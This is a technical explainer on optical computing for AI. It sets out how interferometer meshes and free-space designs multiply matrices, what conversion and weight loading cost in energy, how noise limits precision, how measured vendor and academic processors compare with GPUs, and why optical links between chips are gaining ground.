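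Companies have also made claims about optimisation. IBM's *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025), updated in May 2026, says its partners are showing that "useful quantum is here, now". It reports that Kipu Quantum found approximate solutions to some optimisation problems faster than the commercial solver CPLEX and simulated annealing, a standard classical method. But Kipu chose problems that were difficult for those two methods, and another classical method might do better. Q-CTRL also worked on a scheduling problem with Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks. IBM describes this as the largest demonstration of its kind but gives no figures for savings in time or cost.

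In chemistry, a claim of advantage would be easier to check. The energy calculated for any possible state of a molecule's electrons can never be below the true minimum, so the lower of two such results is always closer to that minimum. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and IBM used up to 77 qubits to study molecular nitrogen and two clusters of iron and sulphur atoms. The calculation also needed the supercomputer Fugaku. IBM says methods of this kind are about as accurate as the leading classical approximations, which is not yet an advantage.

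## How light multiplies matrices, and what conversion costs

Unlike quantum computers, which are designed to reach an answer in fewer steps, optical processors perform the same multiplications and additions as an ordinary chip. Using light is meant to reduce the energy or time each operation takes. Designers concentrate on matrix products because these need only multiplication and addition, which are easy to do with light by weakening a beam and adding beams together.

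### One product on a mesh of interferometers

The basic part is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which has two inputs and two outputs. It divides the incoming light between two arms, delays the light in one arm and recombines the two. The waves reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel if they arrive out of step, so the delay determines how much of each input reaches each output. Heat or a voltage can change the delay, which makes the interferometer programmable (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated photonic computing*).

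If the two inputs have amplitudes x₁ and x₂, the outputs are, with suitable phases,

y₁ = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂

y₂ = −sin θ · x₁ + cos θ · x₂

where the delay sets θ. This is a 2 × 2 matrix multiplied by a list of two numbers. With cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give outputs of 1.1 and −0.2. The power of a beam is its amplitude squared, and the total power is 1.25 both before and after, because an ideal interferometer only redistributes light.

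For this reason, interferometers alone can perform only rotations and reflections. But any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a change of scale along each axis and a second rotation, apart from possible reflections. A chip can therefore multiply N numbers by any N × N matrix as follows:

1. Converters turn the N inputs from digital numbers into voltages. The voltages control modulators, which set the amplitudes of N beams from one laser. A delay of half a wavelength represents a minus sign.
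2. The beams pass through a mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, each of which mixes two neighbouring beams. This is the first rotation.
3. An attenuator weakens each beam by its own factor.
4. A second mesh performs the second rotation. The amplitudes of the N beams now match the N results, apart from a known scale factor.
5. Detectors turn the light into currents, and converters turn the currents back into digital numbers.

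A detector measures power, so on its own it cannot distinguish −0.2 from 0.2. To recover the sign, the chip can mix the output with a reference beam of amplitude 1 and send the mixture to two detectors. They measure powers of (1 − 0.2)²/2 = 0.32 and (1 + 0.2)²/2 = 0.72. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.4, which is twice the answer.

The two meshes and the attenuators together have N² adjustable parts, as many as the matrix has weights. Light crosses a chip about a centimetre wide in less than 100 picoseconds, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). All N² multiplications happen during that time.

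Losses limit the size of a mesh, because each beam passes through about 2N interferometers. If each interferometer lost 1% of the light, 28% would remain at N = 64, but only about a billionth at N = 1,024.

### Free-space and multi-wavelength designs

Other designs avoid long chains of interferometers. In a free-space processor, light travels through air between a display and a panel of adjustable pixels. The brightness of each display pixel represents an input, and the fraction of light each panel pixel lets through represents a weight. A lens can direct all the light for one output onto a single detector. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, built a small version using a Google Pixel phone's screen as the display. Neither brightness nor the fraction let through can be negative, so they split each matrix into positive and negative parts and combined the four resulting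 products.

In a multi-wavelength processor, each input has its own wavelength, and all the wavelengths share one waveguide, a channel that guides light along the chip. Each tiny ring-shaped waveguide responds to one wavelength and diverts a chosen share of it. One detector adds up the diverted light and another adds up the rest. Subtracting one reading from the other allows negative weights.

Zhu and colleagues note that interferometer meshes suit weights that rarely change, because the meshes' delays are slow to adjust. Some newer designs use fast modulators for both inputs and weights.

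### Why light is good at arithmetic and bad at logic

Light suits matrix products because beams normally pass through each other unchanged. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) gives an example of two waveguides that cross on a chip with less than 1/100,000 of the power leaking between them. Many wavelengths can share a waveguide for the same reason, and the usable range of frequencies is about 100,000 times as wide as in electronics. One beam can also feed more than 1,000 places at once, while a digital gate usually drives fewer than ten.

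The speed of light matters much less, because signals travel only about twice as fast in silicon waveguides (about 0.4 times the speed of light) as in the wires of an electronic chip (about 0.2 times).

Logic needs one signal to control another, which is difficult with light because beams normally pass through each other unchanged. Neural networks have the same problem to a lesser extent, because they apply a nonlinear function between matrix products, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without this step, multiplying by matrix A and then by matrix B would be the same as multiplying once by BA, so a network with 100 layers could do no more than a single layer. Some materials make beams interact, but usually only at high intensity. Most designs therefore convert the light to electrical signals after each layer, apply the nonlinear function electronically and convert the result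 back to light.

A group at Penn State produced nonlinearity without special materials by passing light repeatedly through a loop of optical elements that carry the data, as Tkacik (2026) describes in *Q&A*. An element that transmits a fraction x of the light transmits x² after two passes, so the output is no longer proportional to the data. But the data must first be set on the elements, so this method does not by itself let one optical layer feed the next.

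Light is also hard to store because it does not stay in one place. Delaying a signal by one microsecond takes about 200 metres of optical fibre. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, with no practical optical memory, a language model's weights must stay in electronic memory.

### What an optical transistor would need

Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, lists six criteria for a device that could replace the transistor in large logic circuits:

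- Its output has the right form, including wavelength and beam shape, to drive the next device.
- Its output is strong enough to drive at least two other devices.
- It cleans up the signal, so that small errors do not build up from one device to the next.
- Light reflected back into its output does not act as a new input.
- It works without very precise adjustment.
- The difference between 0 and 1 does not depend on how much light the signal has lost on the way.

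Miller found that nearly all proposals failed most of these tests, and that only one device had apparently met them well enough for large systems. An optical transistor would also have to use no more energy than an electronic one. McMahon puts the energy needed to switch a modern transistor at less than 10 attojoules (10⁻¹⁷ joules), about the energy of 60 infrared photons. Some optical resonators respond to light levels near a single photon, but Skalli and Brunner explain in *The thin line for optical neural networks towards broad practical relevance* (2026) that each accepts an extremely narrow range of wavelengths, so manufacturing errors and temperature changes make it practically impossible to connect many of them.

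Optical parts are also much larger than transistors. McMahon estimates that a flat chip can hold about a million optical parts per square centimetre, compared with about 10 billion transistors. The gap in computing power is smaller than this 10,000-fold difference, because a single optical part can perform an entire multiplication, on several wavelengths at once, while heat typically limits an electronic chip to switching only about 3% of its transistors in each clock tick. But size is a serious problem for storing weights. At a million optical parts per square centimetre, a model with 30 billion weights would need 3 square metres of optical chips to hold them all.

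### The energy cost of conversion

Once light is in the chip, multiplying takes almost no additional energy. Most of the energy goes into getting numbers in and out. In an experiment reported in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), the laser delivered 30 milliwatts, while the camera that read the results needed 10 watts.

Let E be the average energy of one conversion. An N × N product has N² multiplications but only N inputs and N outputs, so

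conversion energy per multiplication = 2N × E / N² = 2E/N

With E = 1 picojoule (pJ), this is 31 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule) at N = 64 and 2 fJ at N = 1,024. An electronic chip uses energy for every multiplication, so its energy per multiplication does not fall this way. Anderson and colleagues assume about 300 fJ per multiplication for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

One picojoule is a low estimate if it has to cover the surrounding electronics. Anderson and colleagues assume 10 pJ to convert an input to an analogue signal, 3.2 pJ to convert an output back, 2.4 pJ to amplify the detector's signal and 4.8 pJ for memory access. The total is about 20 pJ for each input and output pair, ten times the figure above. Each multiplication then uses 320 fJ at N = 64, slightly more than on the A100, and 20 fJ at N = 1,024.

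The N in this formula is the size of the optical hardware, not of the AI model. One layer of GPT-3 can contain a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns. A 64 × 64 chip would have to process it in 36,864 pieces, converting the inputs and partial results each time, so conversion would still take 2E/64 per multiplication. Skalli and Brunner call this a largely overlooked problem. The number of conversions then grows with the square of the model's width, as an electronic chip's work does, so the optical chip's saving stays fixed instead of growing with the model.

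### Loading the weights

The formula also assumes that the weights are already in place. Loading them takes another N² conversions. If each weight also costs E to load and the chip uses it R times before replacing it,

energy per multiplication = 2E/N + E/R

With E = 1 pJ, the results are:

| Uses of each weight (R) | N = 64 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,031 fJ | 1,002 fJ |
| 100 | 41 fJ | 12 fJ |
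| 10,000 | 31 fJ | 2 fJ |

If the chip uses each weight only once, it needs more than three times the A100's 300 fJ, whatever the size of the matrix. Loading weights takes less energy than converting inputs and outputs only when R is greater than N/2.

A language model that reads a prompt of 10,000 tokens uses each weight about 10,000 times in one pass. When the model generates text, R is only about the number of users the chip serves at once, unless the hardware can hold the whole model. The attention step is harder still, because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text. Anderson and colleagues found that attention accounts for a large share of the energy but little of the arithmetic.

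Electronic chips also have to fetch weights from memory, and optical multiplication does not speed this up. *LightCode* (2025) simulated language models on combined optical and electronic hardware and found large energy savings but no reduction in delay. Memory bandwidth was a critical bottleneck.

Even holding a weight in place can take a lot of power. Each heater in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* used about 41 milliwatts to delay light by half a wavelength. In a mesh that performed 10 billion products a second, a heater at that setting would use 4 pJ per multiplication, more than ten times as much as the A100. Large optical processors therefore need weights that stay in place with almost no power.

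*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes fixing a model's weights permanently in a block of glass. By its estimate, the energy per use would grow with the cube root of the number of weights, so a model 1,000 times as large would need ten times the energy. The estimate assumes 100 pJ for each input and output, mainly because nonlinear effects in glass require strong pulses of light. The owner would have to replace the hardware to update the model.

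### Noise and precision

Photons arrive at a detector at random. If the average count is n, the actual count typically varies by √n, so the relative error is 1/√n. Distinguishing 2^b levels therefore takes roughly 4^b photons, and each additional bit requires four times as much light. Four bits take roughly 256 photons, and 8 bits take roughly 65,536.

Large products ease this problem because all the light for one output can reach the same detector. At N = 1,024, an 8-bit result needs 64 detected photons per multiplication, or about 0.01 fJ. In simulations, Anderson and colleagues found that the number of photons needed per multiplication fell almost in inverse proportion to the model's width. They expect models with more than 10 billion weights could need less than one photon per multiplication. The laser must supply more light than this to make up for losses on the way.

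Converters set a stricter limit. Zhu and colleagues use a standard formula in which a converter's power doubles with each additional bit and rises in proportion to its speed. By this formula, the output converter that Anderson and colleagues chose, which uses 3.2 pJ at 7 bits, would use 0.4 pJ at 4 bits and 1,600 pJ at 16 bits.

A digital chip that adds up 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers can keep all 26 bits of the result. McMahon says that analogue computers of any kind have difficulty exceeding 10 bits of effective precision. This rules out exact calculations such as accounting, but trained neural networks can often tolerate the errors. Anderson and colleagues simulated a language model with 124 million weights and found almost no loss of quality with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, but a large loss with 5-bit outputs. Training usually needs more precision than running a finished model.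 According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, optical systems have reached 16 bits only by adding digital steps, which bring back some of the conversion overhead.

### The case for very large models

The advantages of optical hardware should be greatest for very large matrices. McMahon considers the most promising near-term design to be a free-space processor that multiplies a vector by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix every nanosecond. It would perform 10¹⁷ multiplications a second, matching 100 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. With the conversion energies that Anderson and colleagues assume, input and output would use about 200 watts, while 100 H100s draw up to 70 kilowatts.

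McMahon thinks optical processors will probably need N above 10,000 before they beat electronic ones. The formula 2E/N suggests a much lower threshold, but it leaves out the laser, the control circuits and the time to move data in and out.

Anderson and colleagues estimated how much energy complete language models would use on optical hardware. Small models would use about as much as on an A100 GPU. MT-NLG, with 530 billion weights, would use about 140 times less, and a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights about 8,500 times less. If converters used 1/32 as much energy and memory used a fifth as much, the largest advantage would exceed 100,000-fold. They acknowledge that this last figure compares future optical hardware with a GPU from 2020.

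These estimates rest on demanding assumptions. The prototype ran only samples of the model's arithmetic, one dot product (one row times one column) at a time, and the rest was simulated. The projected machine would load its weights only once. Holding all of MT-NLG's weights would take 53,000 panels with 10 million pixels each, and the inputs would have to change 10 billion times a second. Anderson and colleagues say that existing prototypes are either much slower or much smaller, and that combining size, speed and efficiency is an open problem.

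A smaller machine would have to swap weights in and out. McMahon's design holds 100 million weights. If each weight takes one byte, loading a new set at the H100's memory bandwidth would take 30 microseconds, enough time for 30,000 products. The liquid-crystal panels in many prototypes take around a millisecond to change, enough time for a million products. A machine that swaps weights would therefore be efficient only if it used each set many thousands of times before changing it.

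### A detailed model from 2026

Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, examined a design that combines many wavelengths, many paths and fast modulators. Earlier projections had multiplied these advantages together. The new model also includes noise, optical losses and the power of every part of the optical core and its converters. It measures efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations:

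| Effective precision | Best optical design | Electronic chips with a similar number format |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 3.9 TOPS/W | about 12 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TOPS/W | 6.1 to 12.3 |
| 8 bits | 0.025 TOPS/W | 2.8 to 4.5 |

The comparison is approximate because analogue noise and digital rounding cause different errors. It also favours the optical design, because the optical figures leave out memory while the electronic figures cover the power of the entire chip package.

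The main problem is weak light, because splitting a beam into more copies leaves less power in each. Optical amplifiers can restore some of it, but they add noise, use power and have a maximum output. As a result, the best 4-bit design has only 35 wavelengths and uses each weight for 70 multiplications at a time, far fewer than the thousands in the most optimistic projections. Receivers and converters take the largest share of the power in the best designs up to 4 bits.

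Morison and colleagues found that more wavelengths or faster modulators would hardly improve efficiency. Lower losses where light enters and leaves components would help more, as would better amplifiers. Doubling the amplifiers' maximum output without using more power would improve efficiency by 16% to 39% in the leading version of the design.

These results do not apply directly to the large free-space processors that McMahon favours, which can add many beams at one detector and keep their weights in place. McMahon expects such processors to succeed first in tasks where the input is already light, such as recognising objects in front of a camera. The processor could work directly on light from the scene and would need to convert only a small result, such as an object's name.

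## Measured performance of optical processors

### Earlier optical computers

Optical computing had its first success in the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers used lenses to turn radar recordings from aircraft into images. A lens performs a Fourier transform on the light passing through it. Electronic computers were far too slow for the job at the time, but they took it over once they became fast enough.

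In the late 1970s Joseph Goodman's group at Stanford designed an optical matrix multiplier with a row of light sources, a mask that held the weights and a row of detectors. Bell Labs showed a small processor made of light-controlled switches in 1990 and hoped that its successors would run far faster than electronic computers. In 2003 the Israeli company Lenslet announced an optical processor for 256 × 256 matrices that performed 8 trillion operations a second.

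None of these displaced electronics, mainly because electronics kept improving. Microprocessors were becoming about a thousand times as fast every twenty years, so a tenfold lead would disappear in less than seven years, and a new kind of computer can easily take that long to develop. Optical matrix multipliers also had to convert their data, and optical logic lacked a switch that met Miller's criteria. Lightmatter, which has its own optical processor, wrote in its post *A New Kind of Computer* that earlier generations "consistently failed to evolve beyond proof-of-concept demonstrations". That description fits most of the earlier processors, but not the radar processors.

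Conditions for optical computing have improved because single processors have nearly stopped getting faster and, as Lightmatter points out, AI can now use number formats with as few as 4 bits.

### Tasks and accuracy

The most completely optical of the recent devices is also one of the smallest. *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) describes an MIT chip, 6 by 5.7 millimetres, that holds a whole neural network with three layers of six neurons and 132 adjustable settings. *Nature Photonics* published the work in December 2024, according to MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*. Each layer is a mesh of interferometers. After each of the first two layers, a detector catches part of every beam, and the resulting current adjusts a ring-shaped modulator that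 the rest of the beam passes through. The fraction of light that gets through therefore depends on the beam's brightness, which provides the nonlinear step without an amplifier or a converter.

The chip identified vowels from six numbers that describe each sound. It classified 92.7% of 294 test sounds correctly, the same accuracy as a digital network of similar size. The team also trained the network directly on the chip. They shifted all the settings at once by small random amounts in one direction and then the other, compared the errors, and moved the settings in the direction that gave the smaller error.

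Microsoft's analogue optical computer is larger but does more of its computation in electronics. The version described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 tiny LEDs as inputs, two panels of adjustable pixels as positive and negative weights, and 16 detectors for each panel. Analogue circuits apply the nonlinear function and send the result back to the LEDs. The signal goes round this loop until it stops changing, and a converter reads it only at the end. This design suits equilibrium models, which are neural networks that apply the same weights repeatedly until their output settles.

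With 256 weights, the machine recognised about 95% of handwritten digits and 86% of clothing images in two standard tests. Running 16 such networks in turn, with 4,096 weights in total, raised these figures to about 98% and 89%. However, ordinary digital layers prepare the images and interpret the output, and in the smaller version they contain about 12,700 weights, so the optical loop holds only 2% of the total. An ordinary digital network of the same size did almost as well, with 95% and 86%. Kalinin and colleagues say such simple tests are unlikely to show what repeated loops can do.

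The machine was also used for optimisation. In one test, it found the best set of transactions to complete out of 46 financial transactions, given what each party could pay or deliver. A much larger demonstration, the reconstruction of a brain scan with more than 200,000 variables, ran on a digital simulation of the machine.

Lightmatter's optical processor was the first to run well-known AI models of moderate size. Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* in *Nature*. It combines six chips with 50 billion transistors and about a million optical components. The optical part consists of four 128 × 128 grids, according to the review *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. The processor ran ResNet, which recognises images, BERT, a language model from 2018, and a program that learned to play Atari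 games. Lightmatter reports that accuracy was close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic, even though the models were not retrained for the hardware.

Two techniques made this possible. The first is to give each block of numbers a common scale. A block containing 300, 45 and 6 becomes 1, 0.15 and 0.02, with a note to multiply by 300 later, so the optical part only handles numbers between −1 and 1. The second is to amplify results before converting them. A converter with 256 levels between −1 and 1 has steps of about 0.008 and would lose a result of 0.003. Amplified eightfold, the result covers three steps, and the processor can divide by eight afterwards. However, any result above 0.125 then exceeds the converter's range.

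In 2026, companies reported running even larger models. The German company Q.ANT says in *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026) that its second-generation processor runs an image generator with 59 million weights. Lumai, which grew out of research at Oxford, reports in *A first for optical compute* (2026) that its Iris Nova server runs Llama language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. Its hardware sends light through three-dimensional space instead of along a chip.

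Lumai's Iris Nova is a hybrid that divides the work between optical and digital hardware, so the size of the model it runs is a poor measure of its optical performance. With enough digital support, even a small optical unit could help run a 70-billion-weight model by processing one piece of a matrix at a time. The share of the arithmetic done optically, and its speed and power use, matter more. Lumai recommends the system especially for processing prompts, a step that reuses each weight many times.

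Academic devices remain much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical processor fitted into a standard server rack and connected to PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. The processor's optical grid has only nine inputs and three outputs.

### Speed on small problems

The team calculated from the 30-millimetre path that light takes about 435 picoseconds to cross the MIT chip. This excludes the time to prepare an input and read the answer.

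Lightelligence built its accelerator, PACE, for low latency. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) presented it in the *Nature* paper *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*. According to Physics World, PACE has more than 16,000 optical components and multiplies lists of 64 numbers. The review *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* gives a latency of 3 nanoseconds per cycle and an average accuracy of 7.61 bits.

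PACE's main task was the Ising problem, which involves spins like those in D-Wave's spin glasses. Each pair's coupling favors either alignment or opposition, and the goal is to find an arrangement that satisfies as many pairs as possible. PACE multiplies the current arrangement by the table of couplings, adds some noise to keep the search from getting stuck, updates the spins and repeats. The review reports that it was about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs, while Physics World reports a factor of 500 and a solution time of 5 nanoseconds. A single cycle takes 3 nanoseconds and the search needs many, so the 5 nanoseconds must refer to one round.

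PACE's lead over GPUs is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the GPU's latency, not from a shortage of arithmetic units. A 64 × 64 product takes about 8,000 operations, which an H100 at peak speed would finish in 8 picoseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a 4.5-microsecond minimum on an A100, which suggests that a GPU spends nearly all its time on such a small product waiting. An electronic circuit designed for low latency, like the one Peffers's team built for Rivest's puzzle, would be a tougher comparison.

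Low latency is still valuable when each small product depends on the one before, but it is less useful for large matrices. PACE would take about 110 microseconds to process the 36,864 pieces of a GPT-3 matrix at 3 nanoseconds each, even if changing the weights took no time. An H100 could read the whole matrix from memory in about 45 microseconds, at one byte per weight.

Compensating for noise can also use up the time saved by computing with light. A signal goes round Microsoft's loop in about 20 nanoseconds and typically settles after nine rounds, or 180 nanoseconds. To reduce noise, the team then sampled the answer for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long as the calculation. For tasks with a continuous answer, they averaged up to 11 repeated runs.

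### Energy for the whole system

The table compares the available efficiency figures for optical processors with those for Nvidia's B300, a current AI chip, at the same number of bits. Efficiency is given in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). The B300 figures come from Nvidia's specifications for peak speed and power.

| Processor | Precision | Optical (TOPS/W) | B300 (TOPS/W) | What the optical figure covers |
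|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT chip | 8-bit converters | 0.09 | about 4 | Chip, with estimated converters and amplifiers; no laser or memory |
| Lightmatter (vendor's figures) | 16-bit format | 0.8 | about 2 | 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, without a breakdown |
| Q.ANT, second generation (vendor's figures) | 16-bit format | 0.00005 | about 2 | Rated power of the processor card; host server excluded |
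| Microsoft (projection) | 8-bit weights | 500 | about 4 | Light sources and amplifiers; converters and weight storage treated as negligible |

On the MIT chip, the heaters that hold the settings use nearly all of the 9.8 picojoules per operation. Converters and amplifiers would add about 1.9 picojoules, a figure that is estimated because the experiment relied on laboratory equipment. The total is 11.7 picojoules if the chip starts each new input as soon as it finishes the last. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect about 0.01 picojoules per operation from a chip with hundreds of neurons per layer and settings that need almost no power to hold.

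Lightmatter's result is the strongest from a built device. Its processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second and uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's B300. Its efficiency is roughly that of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, so Lightmatter's claim of efficiency comparable to electronic systems is fair if it includes older ones.

The comparison is uncertain. A 16-bit format does not guarantee 16-bit accuracy, because noise affects every analogue result before the processor stores it. Lightmatter's speed is exactly a billion operations a second for each of the 65,536 positions in its four grids, which suggests that it is a theoretical peak. The B300's figure is also a peak, and Tao and colleagues reached only 38% of it in training. The B300's power includes the memory in its package, while Lightmatter does not say whether its 78 watts cover any memory outside the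 processor. Lightmatter's servers also contain two ordinary Intel processors for every eight optical ones. The 1.6 watts of light make little difference, because even a laser with 30% efficiency would need only about 5 watts to produce them.

Microsoft's 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a machine that has not been built. It is over 100 times the 4.5 TOPS/W that Kalinin and colleagues give for leading GPUs. The machine would hold 100 million weights in 50 modules and use 806.5 watts, of which 660 would go to the amplifiers behind the detectors and 147 to the light sources. Each module would need 4 million weights, compared with 256 in the prototype, and the loop would have to run 40 times as fast. The prototype currently performs about 26 billion operations a second.

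Converters have little effect on this projection because the signal circulates tens to thousands of times between readings. The saving therefore depends on the model as well as the hardware. An ordinary transformer applies different weights in each layer, so the machine would have to hold all the layers at once or keep reloading its slow panels.

### How a headline figure shrinks

Q.ANT's own pages show how much the choice of boundary matters. A chart on Q.ANT's product page gives 76 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation on its optical material and 2,300 for conventional electronics, a 30-fold advantage. The specifications on the same page list a speed of 8 billion operations a second and a power consumption of 150 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives the energy per operation for the whole card:

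150 watts / 8 billion operations per second = 18.75 nanojoules, or 18,750,000 femtojoules

The whole card uses about 250,000 times the headline figure of 76 femtojoules per operation. If each operation does take 76 femtojoules in the optical part, those operations use 0.6 milliwatts of the card's 150 watts at full speed. The card uses roughly 8,000 times as much energy per operation as the 2,300 femtojoules the chart gives for electronics, and nearly 40,000 times as much as a B300 working with 16-bit numbers.

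Q.ANT's card would use hundreds of times as much energy as the B300 even if every optical step replaced 100 digital operations. The best argument for the card is that counting operations undervalues it, because it can calculate functions such as a cosine in one optical step. A network that uses such functions may need fewer steps. In Q.ANT's own example, one that learned to reproduce an image took about 250 million operations, while a conventional network took 670 million and was less accurate. That 2.7-fold saving is tiny compared with the difference in energy.

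Reported gains also depend on the baseline. In March 2026 Q.ANT announced tests of its new processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) compares them with the company's own first generation, not with GPUs. The new processors multiplied matrices more than 50 times as fast, ran a small image-recognition network 25 times as fast and used a sixth of the energy for typical tasks.

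### Developers' plans and outside tests

Q.ANT aims to reach 100 trillion operations a second by 2028, 12,500 times the speed of its current card. If power stayed at 150 watts, that would give about 0.7 TOPS/W, slightly less than Lightmatter's processor and about a third of what the B300 already achieves at 16 bits. Q.ANT would therefore have to cut the card's power as well, or show that its optical functions save a great deal of digital work.

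Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft envision machines with 100 million to 2 billion weights, built from 50 to 1,000 modules about 4 centimetres across. With the same number of weights per module, a 70-billion-weight Llama model would need 35,000 modules. They say that handling both positive and negative weights in one module could halve this number. The main difficulty is miniaturising the optics, and they suggest tiny lenses and 3D printing as possible solutions.

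Lightelligence has announced PACE2, the second generation of its accelerator. The company blames the slow progress of large optical chips on immature manufacturing and a shortage of suitable packaging. Lightmatter has shifted its focus to optical links. It began the post announcing its processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. It also concedes that moving data would limit the efficiency of AI systems even if arithmetic took almost no energy.

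Lumai, a vendor of optical processors, advertises a 90% reduction in power and plans to reach 50 times the performance of purely electronic accelerators. The company says that ARIA, a British government research agency, is deploying its technology in a laboratory for running AI models, which gives people outside the company a chance to test it.

LRZ, the supercomputing centre in Jülich and the cloud company IONOS already have Q.ANT's processors. In Q.ANT's announcement, Dieter Kranzlmüller, who chairs LRZ's board, called the technology "a promising approach" and said LRZ was evaluating it under real working conditions. LRZ runs the optical cards alongside ordinary processors and GPUs, so it could measure how much electricity each uses to run the same model at the same accuracy.

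Independent theoretical work suggests that small optical processors are unlikely to outperform electronics. McMahon estimates that beating electronics requires a matrix more than 10,000 wide, about 80 times the width of Lightmatter's grids.

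## Optical links between chips

It is easier to use light to carry data between chips than to multiply matrices. An optical link does not need 8-bit precision, because the receiver only has to distinguish a few levels of brightness, and it has no weights to store. Converting the data at each end takes energy, but so does sending fast signals through copper, and the energy copper needs rises steeply with speed and distance.

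### Why copper has a short reach

A copper wire loses more of a signal as the data rate rises. Rapidly changing currents flow only in a thin layer at the wire's surface, which increases the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more energy. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold loss of power. The loss in decibels is proportional to the wire's length, so the remaining power falls exponentially. If a cable loses 20 dB per metre, 1% of the power is left after one metre and 0.01% after two.

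The fastest links in current AI systems send 200 billion bits per second (200 Gbit/s) over each channel. They use four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits and lasts 10 picoseconds. At this speed, a copper cable without its own electronics reaches just under a metre, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026). Moving one bit across it takes about 5 picojoules, of which 4 go to circuits that compensate for distortion in the wire.

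Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs, contains more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres, or about 64 centimetres each on average. Keeping these cables short is one reason manufacturers have packed GPUs so densely. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* notes that such racks consume hundreds of kilowatts, which makes them hard to cool.

### From modulator to detector

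An optical link works as follows:

1. A circuit at the edge of the processor combines many slow streams of bits into a few fast ones.
2. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator varies its brightness to match the bits. The modulator can be a tiny ring, as in some optical processors. Some designs vary the light source's own brightness instead.
3. The light travels through a glass fibre.
4. A detector turns the light into a current. Further circuits amplify it, recover the bits and split them into slow streams again.

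The fibre in the longest-reaching designs loses less than 0.3 dB per kilometre, so more than 99% of the light is left after 100 metres. The loss hardly depends on the data rate, because the light oscillates about 230 trillion times a second and changing its brightness 100 billion times a second barely alters its frequency. The laser and the electronics use nearly all the energy, so a 100-metre link uses about as much as a 5-metre one.

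### Pluggable and co-packaged optics

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules, which fit into sockets on the front of a switch. The signal has to cross the circuit board in copper to reach the module. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss on this path at up to 22 dB, which leaves less than 1% of the power. Co-packaged optics place the modulators and detectors beside the switch chip. This shortens the copper path to millimetres and cuts the loss to about 4 dB, which leaves about 40% of the power.

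Kohli and Teissier estimated the energy per bit for the whole link, including the circuits on the processors:

| Link | Speed per channel | Energy per bit | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | 200 Gbit/s | 5 pJ | about 1 m |
| Pluggable module | 200 Gbit/s | 13.5 pJ | 10 m and beyond |
| Co-packaged, Nvidia and Broadcom | 200 Gbit/s | about 8 pJ | kilometres |
| Microsoft's microLED cable | about 2 Gbit/s | about 7 pJ | up to 50 m |
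| Co-packaged arrays of small lasers (projected) | 32 Gbit/s | about 0.75 pJ | 100 m |

The last two designs send data over hundreds of slow channels, which need simpler electronics than a few fast ones. Kohli and Teissier favour the small lasers in the last row, and the figure in that row is their own projection.

By these estimates, a co-packaged link uses about 40% less energy than a pluggable one. Nvidia claims a larger saving of 70%, from 30 watts per interface to 9. If each interface carries 1.6 trillion bits per second, the energy per bit falls from about 19 picojoules to about 6.

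Co-packaging does not yet make each connection faster. Nvidia's Quantum-X switch has 144 ports of 800 Gbit/s, for a total of 115 Tbit/s, and its largest Spectrum-X model has 512 ports of the same speed, for a total of 409.6 Tbit/s. Nvidia says the Spectrum-6 chip in that Spectrum-X model works with either co-packaged or pluggable optics. Co-packaging could increase bandwidth later because it lets more data leave each square millimetre of the package.

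### Switches that steer light

An ordinary switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads each packet's destination and turns the packet back into light. An optical circuit switch directs the light from one fibre into another, typically with tiny tilting mirrors. Because it doesn't convert the signal or read packets, the same switch can carry faster signals when the equipment at the ends of the link improves.

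An optical circuit switch saves energy mainly by avoiding a second conversion to light and back. A bit that passes through an electronic switch crosses two optical links, which use about 27 pJ in total with pluggable modules, and the switch chip uses additional energy. With an optical circuit switch, the bit crosses only one link, which uses 13.5 pJ. The mirrors add little, since a 136-port switch described by Google draws at most 108 watts, or about 1 pJ per bit if every port carries 800 Gbit/s.

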